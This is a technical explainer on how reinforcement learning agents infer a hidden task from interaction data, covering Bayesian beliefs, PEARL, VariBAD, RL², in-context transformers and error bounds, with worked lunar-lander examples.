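# Inferring the hidden task in multi-task reinforcement learning, and what happens when the inference is wrong

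## Acting when the task is hidden

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers often want one agent to handle many related tasks. For example, a robot arm may need to lift objects of different weights, or a cooking robot may need to work in any kitchen. During training, the engineers usually know which task the agent faces because they set it up. After deployment, often nobody can tell the agent its task, so it has to infer the task from the results of its own actions. It has to keep acting while it does this, sometimes on a wrong estimate.

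### The basic model

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions; in the simplest case it assigns an action to each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end.

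The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

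Lunar Lander, a simulated game long used as a benchmark, fits this model well. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) describes the state as the craft's position, velocity, angle and rate of rotation, plus whether each leg touches the ground. The four actions are to do nothing, fire the main engine, fire the left engine or fire the right engine. Landing on the pad earns 100 to 140 points and crashing loses 100. Using fuel carries a small penalty, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives as 0.3 points per frame for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine.

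Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, built a version of the lander task in which the side engines are swapped in half of the episodes, so that the command for the left engine fires the right one. They also varied the engines' power between two levels, which makes four tasks; with the power fixed, two remain. If the lander is leaning and the "left" command would normally straighten it, the same command tips it further over when the engines are swapped. The two craft behave identically until a side engine fires.

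### Families of tasks

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave this kind of situation its general form. A contextual MDP is a function that takes a context c and returns an MDP:

M(c) = (S, A, Pᶜ, Rᶜ, ρᶜ)

The states S and actions A are the same for every context, but the transition probabilities P, the rewards R and the distribution of starting states ρ may depend on c. For the lander, c has two values, "normal" and "swapped", and only P changes. Hallak and colleagues had in mind a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender, location and device, all of which may be unknown when a visitor arrives.

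One could instead make c part of the state. But c never changes during an episode, so the enlarged process would split into separate parts with no transitions between them, and Hallak and colleagues thought it more efficient to keep one model per context. When the agent cannot see c, the problem is a special case of the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which some of the state is hidden. In this case, the hidden part stays fixed throughout each episode.

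Two narrower models recur in the literature. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) considers tasks that differ by a few underlying quantities, such as the length of a bat, the amount of liquid in a cup or the handling of a car. In a hidden-parameter MDP, a vector θ is drawn at the start of each task and stays fixed until the next, and the probability of the next state is T(s′ | s, a, θ). The 2013 paper keeps the reward the same across tasks, but the generalised version used in *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) lets the hidden quantities alter the reward too. The lander also has a variant of this sort, in *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent must land without being told the gravity, the wind or the strength of the turbulence. An agent that misjudges gravity slightly will probably just land a little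 harder, whereas a guess about whether the engines are swapped is either right or wrong.

The other model, the latent MDP, has a finite list of tasks. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a model in which the environment picks one of M possible MDPs at the start of each episode, with known or unknown weights, and does not reveal which. The two-task lander is a latent MDP with M = 2 and weights of one half. Kwon and colleagues note that earlier papers had called the same model a hidden-model MDP, a concurrent MDP, multitask reinforcement learning and, confusingly, a contextual MDP. The latent MDP does differ from Hallak and colleagues' model in assigning probabilities to the tasks. Theirs assumes none, so even an adversary might choose the context.

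All these models assume that the context stays fixed during an episode. Some work, such as *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022), lets the context change mid-episode, so earlier evidence can become outdated.

### Why the label is missing, and what it is worth

In a simulator, the task label is available because a programmer set the friction or the engine mode. Outside a simulator, there may be no label. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef that practises in many kitchens and then has to work in a customer's kitchen it has never seen. Websites try to recognise returning visitors by cookies, but a new visitor has none, and a child may be using a parent's tablet. A label can also become outdated, for example when the friction in a robot's joints rises with wear (Benjamins,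 Eimer and colleagues, 2022, *Contextualize Me*). Better sensors do not always help, because two different contexts can produce the same observation, as *When to ASK* (2026) notes.

Benjamins and colleagues show why the missing label matters with a toy problem that has three states. In the first context, an action leads to a state with a reward of 10. In the second, the same action leads to a different state with a reward of 1. In the third, it leads to the same state as in the first, but the reward there is only 1. A policy that sees only the current state has to treat all three cases alike. They generalise this into a theorem that a policy optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy takes the context as an input. This is because of conflict states, which the agent can reach in two contexts but which require a different action in each. For the lander, almost any state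 in which the craft is leaning badly is a conflict state.

The task label may help very little where there are no conflict states. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the mass and length of a pole balanced on a moving cart, and noted that the best policy stays the same, such as pushing the cart left when the pole falls left. On the same problem, Benjamins and colleagues trained one agent on 64 pole lengths without telling it the length, and a specialist agent for each length. The single agent completed about 40% fewer episodes. If the best action hardly depends on the pole, much of the specialists' lead probably came from having only one task to learn, rather than from knowing which task it was. When the same team added the context to the agent's input, a simulated walker moving through fluid of varying viscosity learned faster and performed better in the end, but average performance on a pendulum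 of varying length did not meaningfully change.

The swapped engines give a cleaner comparison. Xu and colleagues trained two agents on the same mixture of landers and gave only one of them the exact engine mode. Over five runs, the agent without it earned far less reward during training, which they argue is because the lander's position and motion do not reveal the mode. An agent that receives the true context is called an oracle. Researchers compare ordinary agents with oracles to estimate roughly how much reward an agent loses by not knowing the task.

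### Making the belief part of the state

The agent that did so badly on the lander was memoryless: it chose its actions from the current state alone, ignoring the earlier states, actions and rewards it had observed. Kwon and colleagues show that with M equally likely tasks, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of what the best policy that uses the history earns, or at least half for two tasks. But rewards in their setting are never negative, so the guarantee does not carry over to the lander, which can lose 100 points by crashing.

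An agent that does read its history can form a belief, a probability distribution over the possible contexts, and revise it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The Bayes-adaptive view makes that belief b a part of the state. The agent now moves through pairs (s, b), which Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VARIBAD*, call hyper-states. If the contexts form a finite list, the reward for an action is the average over the belief,

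R⁺(s, b, a) = Σ b(c) Rᶜ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all contexts c. The probabilities of the next state are averages of the same kind, and the new belief follows from the old one and the latest observation. The result is an ordinary MDP again, with a larger state. A policy that maximises the return in it is Bayes-optimal: it gathers information about the task, but only as far as the information pays for itself within the time available.

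To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the lander's belief starts at one half for each engine mode, and at a critical moment the correct side burst saves the landing (+100) while the wrong one causes a crash (−100). Guessing then has an expected reward of zero. A short test burst high above the ground lowers the reward by a few hundredths of a point, and the direction in which the craft starts to turn reveals the mode, which raises the expected reward to nearly 100. Close to the ground, the same burst could tip the craft too far to recover. A policy on hyper-states can account for both the benefit and the risk of testing because its input includes the belief and the altitude. A policy that acts only on the most likely context assigns no value to testing.

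Even a Bayes-optimal agent cannot outperform an agent that knows the task from the start. Zintgraf and colleagues compare the two in a small grid where the agent must find an unknown goal, which stays in the same place for six episodes of 15 steps each. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically, and from the second episode on it does as well as the agent that knew the goal all along. Posterior sampling, a common shortcut, took all six episodes to catch up. In this method, the agent draws one possible goal from its belief, walks straight there, updates the belief and draws again.

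It matters here that the goal stays fixed. If the environment draws a new context for every episode, the agent loses reward each time because it doesn't know which context it is in. Hallak and colleagues observed that its total shortfall against an agent that knows the context therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however well it has learned the individual tasks.

Exact planning over hyper-states is feasible only for the smallest problems, because there are too many possible beliefs and computing the correct one is often itself hard. Practical methods learn an approximation, usually with a neural network that estimates the context from the history.

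### Multi-task, meta- and in-context learning

Three research areas deal with families of tasks, and they differ mainly in what the agent knows about the task. In multi-task reinforcement learning, the agent is told which task it faces. For example, Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau (2021), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations*, trained an agent on 50 simulated robot-arm tasks and gave it a short written description of each, which a language model had converted into numbers. They point out that nothing is hidden in this setting because the description identifies the task.

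Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, which it must identify for itself. Beck and colleagues regard multi-task learning as the easier version of this problem. Many meta-reinforcement learning methods try to reduce the problem to that version by estimating the context and passing the estimate to the policy as though it had been given. Others skip the explicit estimate and train a single network to map history to action. According to *MATE* (2026), a separate estimate can make training more stable and the agent easier to interpret, but it requires extra training objectives or assumptions about the form of the belief. A network without a separate estimate can still be mistaken about its task, but the mistake is harder to find.

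In-context reinforcement learning covers agents that adapt without changing their weights. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it by this property, and *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) treats it as a family of methods within meta-reinforcement learning. RL², an early method, already worked this way. As Beck and colleagues describe it, a recurrent network (one with memory across steps) reads each new state along with the previous action and reward, and keeps its memory between episodes of the same task. MAML, another well-known meta-learning method, instead adjusts the policy's weights after collecting some data from the new task. According to *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in-context agents typically do better on a new task as their history grows. The "context" is that history, not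 the hidden variable of a contextual MDP.

### Where the estimate can fail

Without a label, all of these agents depend on an estimate of the task, whether it is an explicit belief or implicit in a network's memory. Xu and colleagues give three reasons the estimate may be wrong: limited interaction, a poorly constructed inference model, and deliberate perturbation by an adversary. A lander that has not yet fired a side engine has no evidence about the swap. If its model of the engines is faulty, it may draw the opposite conclusion from a test burst, and if someone has tampered with its angle readings, it may become quite certain of the wrong mode. More data will fix a lack of evidence, but it can also make the agent more confident in a mistake caused by a bad model or tampering. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent that trusts its estimate blindly risks large losses of performance and, where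 safety is at stake, catastrophic failure. Researchers have relied almost entirely on simulation to study how often this happens, how much harm it does, and how far a policy can be made to tolerate a wrong estimate.

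## How interaction data become an estimate of the task

Bayes' rule turns an interaction history into a correct belief about the task if the agent has an accurate model of each possible task. It seldom has one, so most practical methods train a neural network to approximate that belief.

### Bayes' rule on a list of tasks

Suppose that there are finitely many contexts and that the agent starts with a belief b(c) in each. It takes action a in state s and observes a reward r and a next state s′. Its new belief is

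b′(c) = b(c) · Pᶜ(s′, r | s, a) / Σ b(k) · Pᵏ(s′, r | s, a),

where the sum runs over all contexts k. The factor Pᶜ(s′, r | s, a) is the likelihood, the probability of this observation if c is the true context. The denominator makes the new beliefs add up to one.

Suppose that wind makes a single test burst an unreliable sign of the lander's engine mode. In this invented example, the craft turns the normal way after 80% of bursts if the engines are normal, and after 20% if they are swapped. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each mode. After one normal turn, its belief in normal engines is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80. Each normal turn multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so three in a row raise the odds from 1 to 4, 16 and 64, and the belief to 0.80, 0.94 and 0.985. A turn the other way divides the odds by 4, which cancels one normal turn.

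These numbers depend on the likelihoods. If the agent's model wrongly uses 0.6 and 0.4, each observation multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same three observations raise its belief to just 0.77. The agent will probably waste some fuel on extra tests. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 but the model uses 0.8 and 0.2, three misleading turns in a row happen in 6.4% of cases (0.4³) and leave the agent 98.5% sure of the wrong mode.

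Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the observations are independent once the context is fixed. A steady crosswind may turn the craft the same way after all three bursts, and the update will then treat the effect of one wind as three separate pieces of evidence. A context that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes. The rule also gives tampered readings the same weight as any others.

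An agent that does not know the context chooses actions from its history alone, so its probability of choosing a given action is the same under every context and cancels out of the update. The probabilities do not cancel if someone who knew the task collected the data, because their choices are then evidence about the task.

Beck and colleagues point out that the belief over tasks is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the belief and the current state together contain everything in the history that an optimal policy needs. A method can therefore compress a long history into a belief without losing reward, provided the belief is correct.

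### Regression on known contexts

A robot's mass and friction can take a continuous range of values, and it is hard to write down the likelihood of a particular stumble. In a simulator, however, engineers choose the context themselves, so they can generate as many pairs of history and true context as they like. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, used such pairs for system identification, the estimation of a system's physical parameters from its behaviour. They trained two networks. The first is a policy that takes the robot's state and its true parameters μ and outputs an action. The second, φ, takes a short history H of recent states and actions and predicts μ. Training minimises the squared error

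Σ ‖φ(Hᵢ) − μᵢ‖²

over the simulated histories. In use, the agent runs φ at every time step and passes the prediction to the policy as though it were the truth.

The first version performed much worse than the same policy with the true parameters. All the histories in its training data came from a policy that knew the parameters. In use, when φ made a small error, the policy acted as if it were controlling a slightly different robot. The resulting motion was unlike anything in the training data, so φ's next prediction was worse. Yu and colleagues fixed this by running the policy on φ's own wrong predictions, adding the resulting histories to the training data with the correct labels, and retraining φ. After three to five rounds, the agent did almost as well as one with the true parameters. They tested it on four simulated problems, including a hopping robot and an arm that throws a block.

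The agent can estimate a summary of the physical parameters instead of the parameters themselves. In *RMA* (2021), a method for legged robots, one network compresses the true parameters into a shorter vector that records only how the robot's behaviour should change, and a second network learns to predict that vector from recent states and actions. This second network also trains on histories produced when the robot acts on the network's imperfect predictions. A version for two-legged robots, in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022), reads only the last 70 time steps, or about two seconds of motion, so older evidence has no effect on the estimate.

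A drawback of training with squared error is that the network learns to predict the average of the possible contexts, weighted by their probability given the history. If a history fits loads of 1 kg and 5 kg equally well, the network predicts 3 kg, so the policy receives the same input as when the load is certainly 3 kg. For the lander, if +1 stands for normal engines and −1 for swapped ones, the best prediction under squared error before the first side burst is 0. No engine has that setting, and a policy trained on the true labels has never received it as input.

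A network that outputs probabilities avoids this problem. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) trains a belief network to predict the true task description from the history, so the agent needs the description only during training. If the training loss is −log q(c | history), where q is the probability the network assigns to the true context c, the best possible output is the Bayesian belief for the mixture of tasks and histories in the training data. A different mixture may call for a different belief.

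### PEARL: a product of Gaussians

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced PEARL, which needs no description of the context. It has to know only which training histories belong to the same task. PEARL represents the task as a vector z of a few numbers whose meaning emerges in training. Its context encoder reads each transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) separately and outputs a mean mₙ and a variance vₙ, which define a Gaussian distribution over z. The belief is the product of these Gaussians, rescaled so that the total probability is one:

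q(z | history) ∝ Π N(z; mₙ, vₙ).

The product does not depend on the order of the transitions. Rakelly and colleagues argue that order should not matter, because an unordered collection of transitions is enough to identify an MDP. When they used a recurrent network instead, the agent did about as well but took longer to train.

A product of Gaussians is itself a Gaussian. For a single component of z, its variance v and mean m are given by

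1/v = Σ 1/vₙ and m = v · Σ mₙ/vₙ.

The variance does not depend on the means. Each transition adds a positive term to 1/v, so the belief narrows with every transition, even when the transitions' means are far apart. For example, two transitions with mean 0 and variance 1 give a belief with mean 0 and variance 0.5, and so do two transitions with variance 1 and means of −3 and +3. Fifty transitions at −3 and fifty at +3 give a belief centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, even though each transition's mean is three of its own standard deviations from zero.

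The formula is correct if each transition is an independent noisy reading of the same z and the encoder estimates the noise correctly. It is wrong if the transitions share an error or come from two different tasks. When they come from different tasks, disagreement between them should make the agent less certain, but the encoder cannot account for this disagreement because it computes each variance from one transition alone.

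Transitions that carry no information can also narrow the belief. If a lander has fired only its main engine, its transitions contain no information about the side engines, so the encoder should give each one infinite variance. If it outputs 100 instead, 200 such transitions reduce the belief's variance to 0.5, and the agent appears fairly certain about the side engines without having fired them.

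PEARL trains its encoder through the critic, a network that predicts the return from the state, the action and z. The encoder's weights change so as to reduce

(the critic's prediction error)² + β · KL(q(z | history) ‖ N(0, I)).

The KL divergence here measures how far the belief is from a standard Gaussian. Training therefore pushes the encoder to drop any information about the task that does not improve the critic's predictions. Rakelly and colleagues found that training the encoder this way worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards or to maximise the return directly.

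In a new task, the agent does posterior sampling by drawing a new z from this learned belief for each episode. On six simulated locomotion problems, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training data than earlier methods, and its final performance was 50–100% higher on five of them. These scores exclude the first two episodes in each new task, which the agent used to gather data.

One experiment shows why PEARL samples z. A simulated point robot had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when it was close to the goal. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes. A version whose encoder output a single value of z failed because it could not try one goal for a whole episode and a different one in the next.

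The encoder was also sensitive to which policy had collected its histories. Performance dropped considerably when Rakelly and colleagues trained it on transitions from the entire training run instead of recent ones, which resemble what a deployed agent will collect. This mismatch between training and deployment data is more severe for encoders that learn from a fixed dataset.

### VariBAD: a belief that has to predict the future

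PEARL's policy receives one sample from the belief, whereas VariBAD's receives the belief itself. Zintgraf and colleagues use a recurrent network that reads the history step by step and, after each step t, outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian qₜ over a task vector m. A second network, the decoder, takes a state, an action and a sample of m, and predicts the reward and the next state. The two train together to maximise

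ELBOₜ = E[log p(all states and rewards | m)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁),

where m is a draw from qₜ and p is the probability that the decoder gives to what actually happened. The name stands for "evidence lower bound", because the quantity is never higher than the log-probability of the data under the model.

The first term covers the whole run, including steps after t, which the training record already contains. The encoder therefore has to extract from the first few steps whatever helps to predict states that the agent has not yet reached. The second term penalises changes from the previous belief, and the first belief is a standard Gaussian. The full objective is

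expected return + λ · Σ ELBOₜ,

where the sum runs over all time steps and λ sets the weight of the prediction task. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the policy on the return and the encoder on the ELBO separately, since letting the return influence the encoder brought little benefit. After training, the agent does not use the decoder.

A Gaussian over m can still represent a complicated belief over tasks, because the decoder can map different regions of m to very different predictions. In the small grid with a hidden goal, where m had five components, the decoder's predicted chance of a reward dropped to zero for each square the agent had searched and stayed positive for the others. When the agent found the goal, the variance of m fell almost to zero. From the third episode on, the agent did as well as one that knew the goal. The exact Bayes-optimal agent reached that level one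 episode earlier.

On four simulated locomotion problems, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and VariBAD performed nearly as well as an oracle. PEARL performed well only from the third episode. The comparison somewhat favours VariBAD, because PEARL is not designed for a high return in the first episode.

VariBAD can fail because training rewards its encoder for capturing anything that improves prediction, including details that don't affect which action is best. The encoder's variance is also only as reliable as the network has learned to make it on the training tasks. Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks the formal guarantees of some older Bayesian methods.

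### RL²: an estimate in the network's memory

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is essentially VariBAD without the decoder and ELBO, trained on reward alone. Its recurrent network keeps its memory across the episodes of a task, and training maximises the total reward over all of them. Since different tasks reward different actions, the network gets more reward if its memory holds something that works like a belief about the task, though nobody specifies what form this takes.

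Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits, tasks with a single state in which each action, or "arm", pays out with an unknown probability. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 6.7, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method that approximates the Bayes-optimal strategy. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9, the Gittins index 463.7, and random pulls 249.6. To find out why RL² fell short, they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it then performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a good enough estimate, but training on reward had not produced it.

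Duan and colleagues also generated random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned 156.2, more than any of the hand-designed methods, the best of which earned 150.2. Over 100 episodes it fell behind, earning 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. They attribute its lead over 10 episodes to having learned to stop exploring sooner, since 10 episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in such an MDP. In a short run, an agent can therefore earn more by acting on a rough estimate than by exploring further to refine it.

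### Transformers that learn from recorded histories

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained an agent without letting it interact with the training tasks at all. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on thousands of tasks and saved each complete learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then learned to predict every action from the history before it, by minimising

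−Σ log P(aₜ | earlier history, current observation).

The actions in these records improve over time, so to predict them well, the transformer has to infer from past rewards what the algorithm had learned by then. In a new task, the transformer's weights stay fixed, and its input is the history it generates itself.

One test task was Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal and episodes of 20 steps. The transformer became nearly optimal only if its input was long enough to hold two to four episodes. With a shorter input, the steps that revealed the goal drop out of the input before the agent can use them again. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour mostly failed to improve in new tasks because its training data contained no examples of an agent working out the task.

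Such agents also have a prior, the belief they start with, but it is implicit in the weights. Laskin and colleagues trained agents on bandits in which the odd-numbered arms were the good ones 95% of the time, then tested them on bandits that favored the even-numbered arms instead. Algorithm Distillation adapted nearly as well as the hand-designed algorithm it had imitated, but RL² did not. A designer who uses Bayes' rule can inspect the prior and correct it, whereas a trained network's prior may show up only in a test like this one.

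The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, learns to predict the best action directly. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, build each training example in four steps. They draw a task, collect a set D of transitions from it, pick a state s, and label s with an action a* that is optimal in that task. The transformer receives s and the first j transitions of D, and training minimises

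−Σ log M(a* | s, Dⱼ)

over all lengths j, where M is the probability that the transformer gives to the correct action. In a new task, D is empty at first, and the agent adds its own transitions after each episode.

The transformer never receives the context as an input or a label, yet its ideal output depends on a belief about it:

M(a | s, D) = Σ b(c) πᶜ(a | s),

where b is the Bayesian belief after D and πᶜ is the optimal policy for context c. If the belief in normal engines is 0.8 and the lander needs straightening, the output is 0.8 for one side engine and 0.2 for the other. Drawing an action from this output amounts to drawing a context from the belief and acting optimally for it. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is then equivalent to posterior sampling, under certain conditions.

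The transformer performs exact posterior sampling if it fits its training distribution perfectly, if whoever collected D chose actions without knowing the task, and if it also reads the actions it has already taken in the current episode. Without those earlier actions, it draws a new context at every step, so an agent unsure whether its goal is to the left or the right may go back and forth. The version that Lee and colleagues tested on MDPs leaves this input out, so it only approximates posterior sampling.

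The approximation worked well in their simulations. On bandits with five arms, DPT matched the standard hand-designed algorithms. In a 10 × 10 Dark Room with goals that were not in the training data, DPT achieved an average return of 61.5 when given recordings of random behaviour that averaged 1.1. Lee and colleagues also note that use can differ from training in that the agent visits other states, the tasks may come from another distribution, and the agent's own policy now collects the history. The method also needs optimal actions as labels, though actions from another trained agent worked nearly as well.

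### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly changed what such transformers learn from and how they process it. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, start from the weakness that a transformer trained to imitate recorded actions will also imitate bad ones. Their version instead predicts the value Q of each action given the history, meaning the return that it should lead to. The training target for Q is

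r + max Q(next state, a′, longer history),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. In a Dark Room task with randomly collected training data, this agent earned an average of 14.46. Without the history as input, it earned 0.38. The task cannot be solved without knowing the goal, so almost all of the reward depended on inference from the history. With expert data, the two figures were 18.29 and 0.34. The margins of error cover variation between episodes but not between training runs, though the differences are very large.

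Lin and colleagues also warn against mixing histories from different tasks in one input. If two tasks look identical but reward opposite actions, a pool of unlabelled histories from both does not show which task the agent is in, however large the pool is. A few rewards from the current task help the agent tell them apart.

*Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) modifies both Algorithm Distillation and DPT by dividing part of the transformer into specialised subnetworks and adding a router that selects which of them process a given history. An extra training loss makes the router treat histories from the same task alike and histories from different tasks differently. The router's output therefore represents the task explicitly, where previously the network's estimate was only implicit. The paper also cites AMAGO, which trains transformers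 on whole episodes by reinforcement learning, much as RL² trains a recurrent network. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this line of work from RL² and VariBAD to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a much larger system.

### Fitting coefficients to learned functions

The remaining family of methods replaces the encoder with a linear regression. A function encoder learns a set of basis functions from the training tasks and describes the reward or transition function of a new task as a weighted sum of them. The weights, or coefficients, are the estimate of the task. The agent can calculate them from a batch of data in one step, without further training.

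Behavioural foundation models use the same idea for rewards. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe how they work. During training there are no tasks, only an environment. The model learns a vector of features φ(s) for every state and a policy for every coefficient vector z, where the policy for z maximises the reward φ(s)ᵀz. To specify a task, the user supplies the rewards r(s) of a sample of states, and the model computes

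ẑ = the z that minimises the average of (φ(s)ᵀz − r(s))².

It then runs the policy for ẑ. If the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, ẑ reproduces it and the policy is optimal for the task. In practice, most rewards are not exact weighted sums of the features.

Least squares then gives priority to the most common states, which may not be the important ones. Suppose that 10 states out of 1,000 have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. An estimate of zero everywhere has an average squared error of only 0.01, but the resulting policy has no reason to go anywhere. Tu and colleagues prove a bound on the return that an agent loses by acting on an estimated reward r̂ instead of the true reward r:

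loss ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖r̂ − r‖∞.

The second factor is the largest error in the reward of any state. In the first, ΔM is the difference between how often the two optimal policies, one for r̂ and one for r, visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy that is optimal for r̂ earns at least as much under r̂ as the other policy does, so it can earn less under r only because r̂ and r differ in states that the two policies visit unequally often. A wrong estimate therefore loses no reward if it leads the agent to the same states as the right one. Least squares does not account for where the policy will go, and it minimises the average error, whereas the bound depends on the largest error.

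Tu and colleagues' alternative, BLS, adjusts ẑ to widen the gap between the estimated rewards of high-reward states and all other states. A penalty keeps the result close to the least-squares solution. On nine simulated navigation and manipulation problems, averaged over five ways of learning the features, BLS raised the success rate from 28.7% to 35.1%. Two methods that adapt z through 20 further episodes in the new task reached 20.8% and 27.7%.

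They also varied the number of features in one of the mazes, while the number of states with known rewards stayed the same. The success rates were:

| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| BLS | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

More features can describe the reward more closely, but the regression then has to determine more coefficients from the same data. This may explain why least squares collapsed, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. BLS also has weaknesses. It relies on the observation that rewards that rank states similarly usually lead to similar behaviour, which Tu and colleagues do not prove, and the best penalty strength depends on how rare high rewards are.

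### A guess, a sample or the whole belief

Least squares and Yu and colleagues' regression give the policy a single estimate, PEARL gives it a sample, and VariBAD gives it the whole belief. This choice can affect the expected reward. In the lander task, suppose the agent correctly assigns a probability of 0.8 to normal engines, and the next side burst decides between a landing (+100) and a crash (−100). An agent that acts on the most likely context succeeds 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 60. An agent that acts on a sampled context succeeds if the sample matches the truth, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, for an expected reward of 36.

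If the craft is still high enough, an agent that uses the whole belief can first fire more test bursts, each as informative as before. It might continue until one mode is ahead by three observations, which takes about four more bursts on average. Its belief in that mode is then 0.985, and the expected reward is about 97, minus a little for the fuel.

Sampling does worst here because the agent decides only once. When the same task lasts for many episodes, sampling helps because the agent keeps trying alternatives. An agent that always follows its best guess may never collect the evidence that would correct it, as happened to the version of PEARL with a single value of z.

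Even with sampling, an agent that always acts optimally for some possible context never takes an action whose only benefit is information. For a lander that knows which mode its engines are in, a test burst high above the ground is never the best action, so neither ideal posterior sampling nor a DPT that had learned its training data perfectly would choose it. This does no harm on bandits, where every arm is the best one in some task. DPT's success on bandits is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on problems like the lander's.

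Passing on the whole belief makes learning harder, because the policy must learn how to act under every degree of uncertainty as well as in every task. In RL² and the transformers, training determines how much of the belief the network retains, and this is hard to check from its outputs. If DPT gives two actions a probability of one half each, it may not have identified the task, or it may have identified one in which both actions are equally good.

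## How a wrong estimate leads to bad decisions

A wrong estimate reduces reward only if it changes what the agent does, so the size of the loss depends on how long the consequences last and on what the agent could have done instead.

### A bound on the error

Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a wrong estimate can distort an agent's predictions. Their agent's context encoder outputs a vector z, and a learned model uses z to predict rewards and next states. They compare these predictions with the ones the same model would make if it received the true task instead of z. Let ε_R be the largest difference in predicted reward over all states and actions, and ε_P the largest difference in predicted transition probabilities. For any fixed policy, the two predicted returns then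 differ by at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · R_max · ε_P / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring.

The transition error ε_P adds up the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. If a model puts a robot's risk of falling at 0% per step when it should be 0.5%, the model's probability that the robot stays upright is also off by half a percentage point, so ε_P is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01.

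Roughly 1/(1 − γ) future steps matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A reward error can recur at each of these steps, which gives one factor of 1/(1 − γ). A transition error can also recur at each step, and each time it may put the agent in a different state from the predicted one and affect all later rewards, which gives the second factor.

Suppose the maximum reward is 1, there is no reward error, and the transition error is 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 and the highest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the highest possible return is 100, so the same error could in principle account for almost all the return the agent might earn.

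An upper bound allows for such a loss but does not show that it occurs. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step on its feet and nothing after a fall, and its true risk of falling is 0.5% per step. A model that estimates the risk as zero predicts a return of 100 at γ = 0.99. The true return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 66.9, so the prediction is too high by 33, a third of the error the bound allows. At γ = 0.9, the model predicts 10 and the true return is 9.6.

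Even this error is harmless if the robot has no better way of walking, because it would have walked the same way with a correct model. But suppose it could also shuffle along without any risk of falling and earn 0.9 per step, for a return of 90. The model predicts a return of 100 for the normal gait, so the robot chooses that gait and earns 66.9 on average, about 23 less than it would have earned by shuffling.

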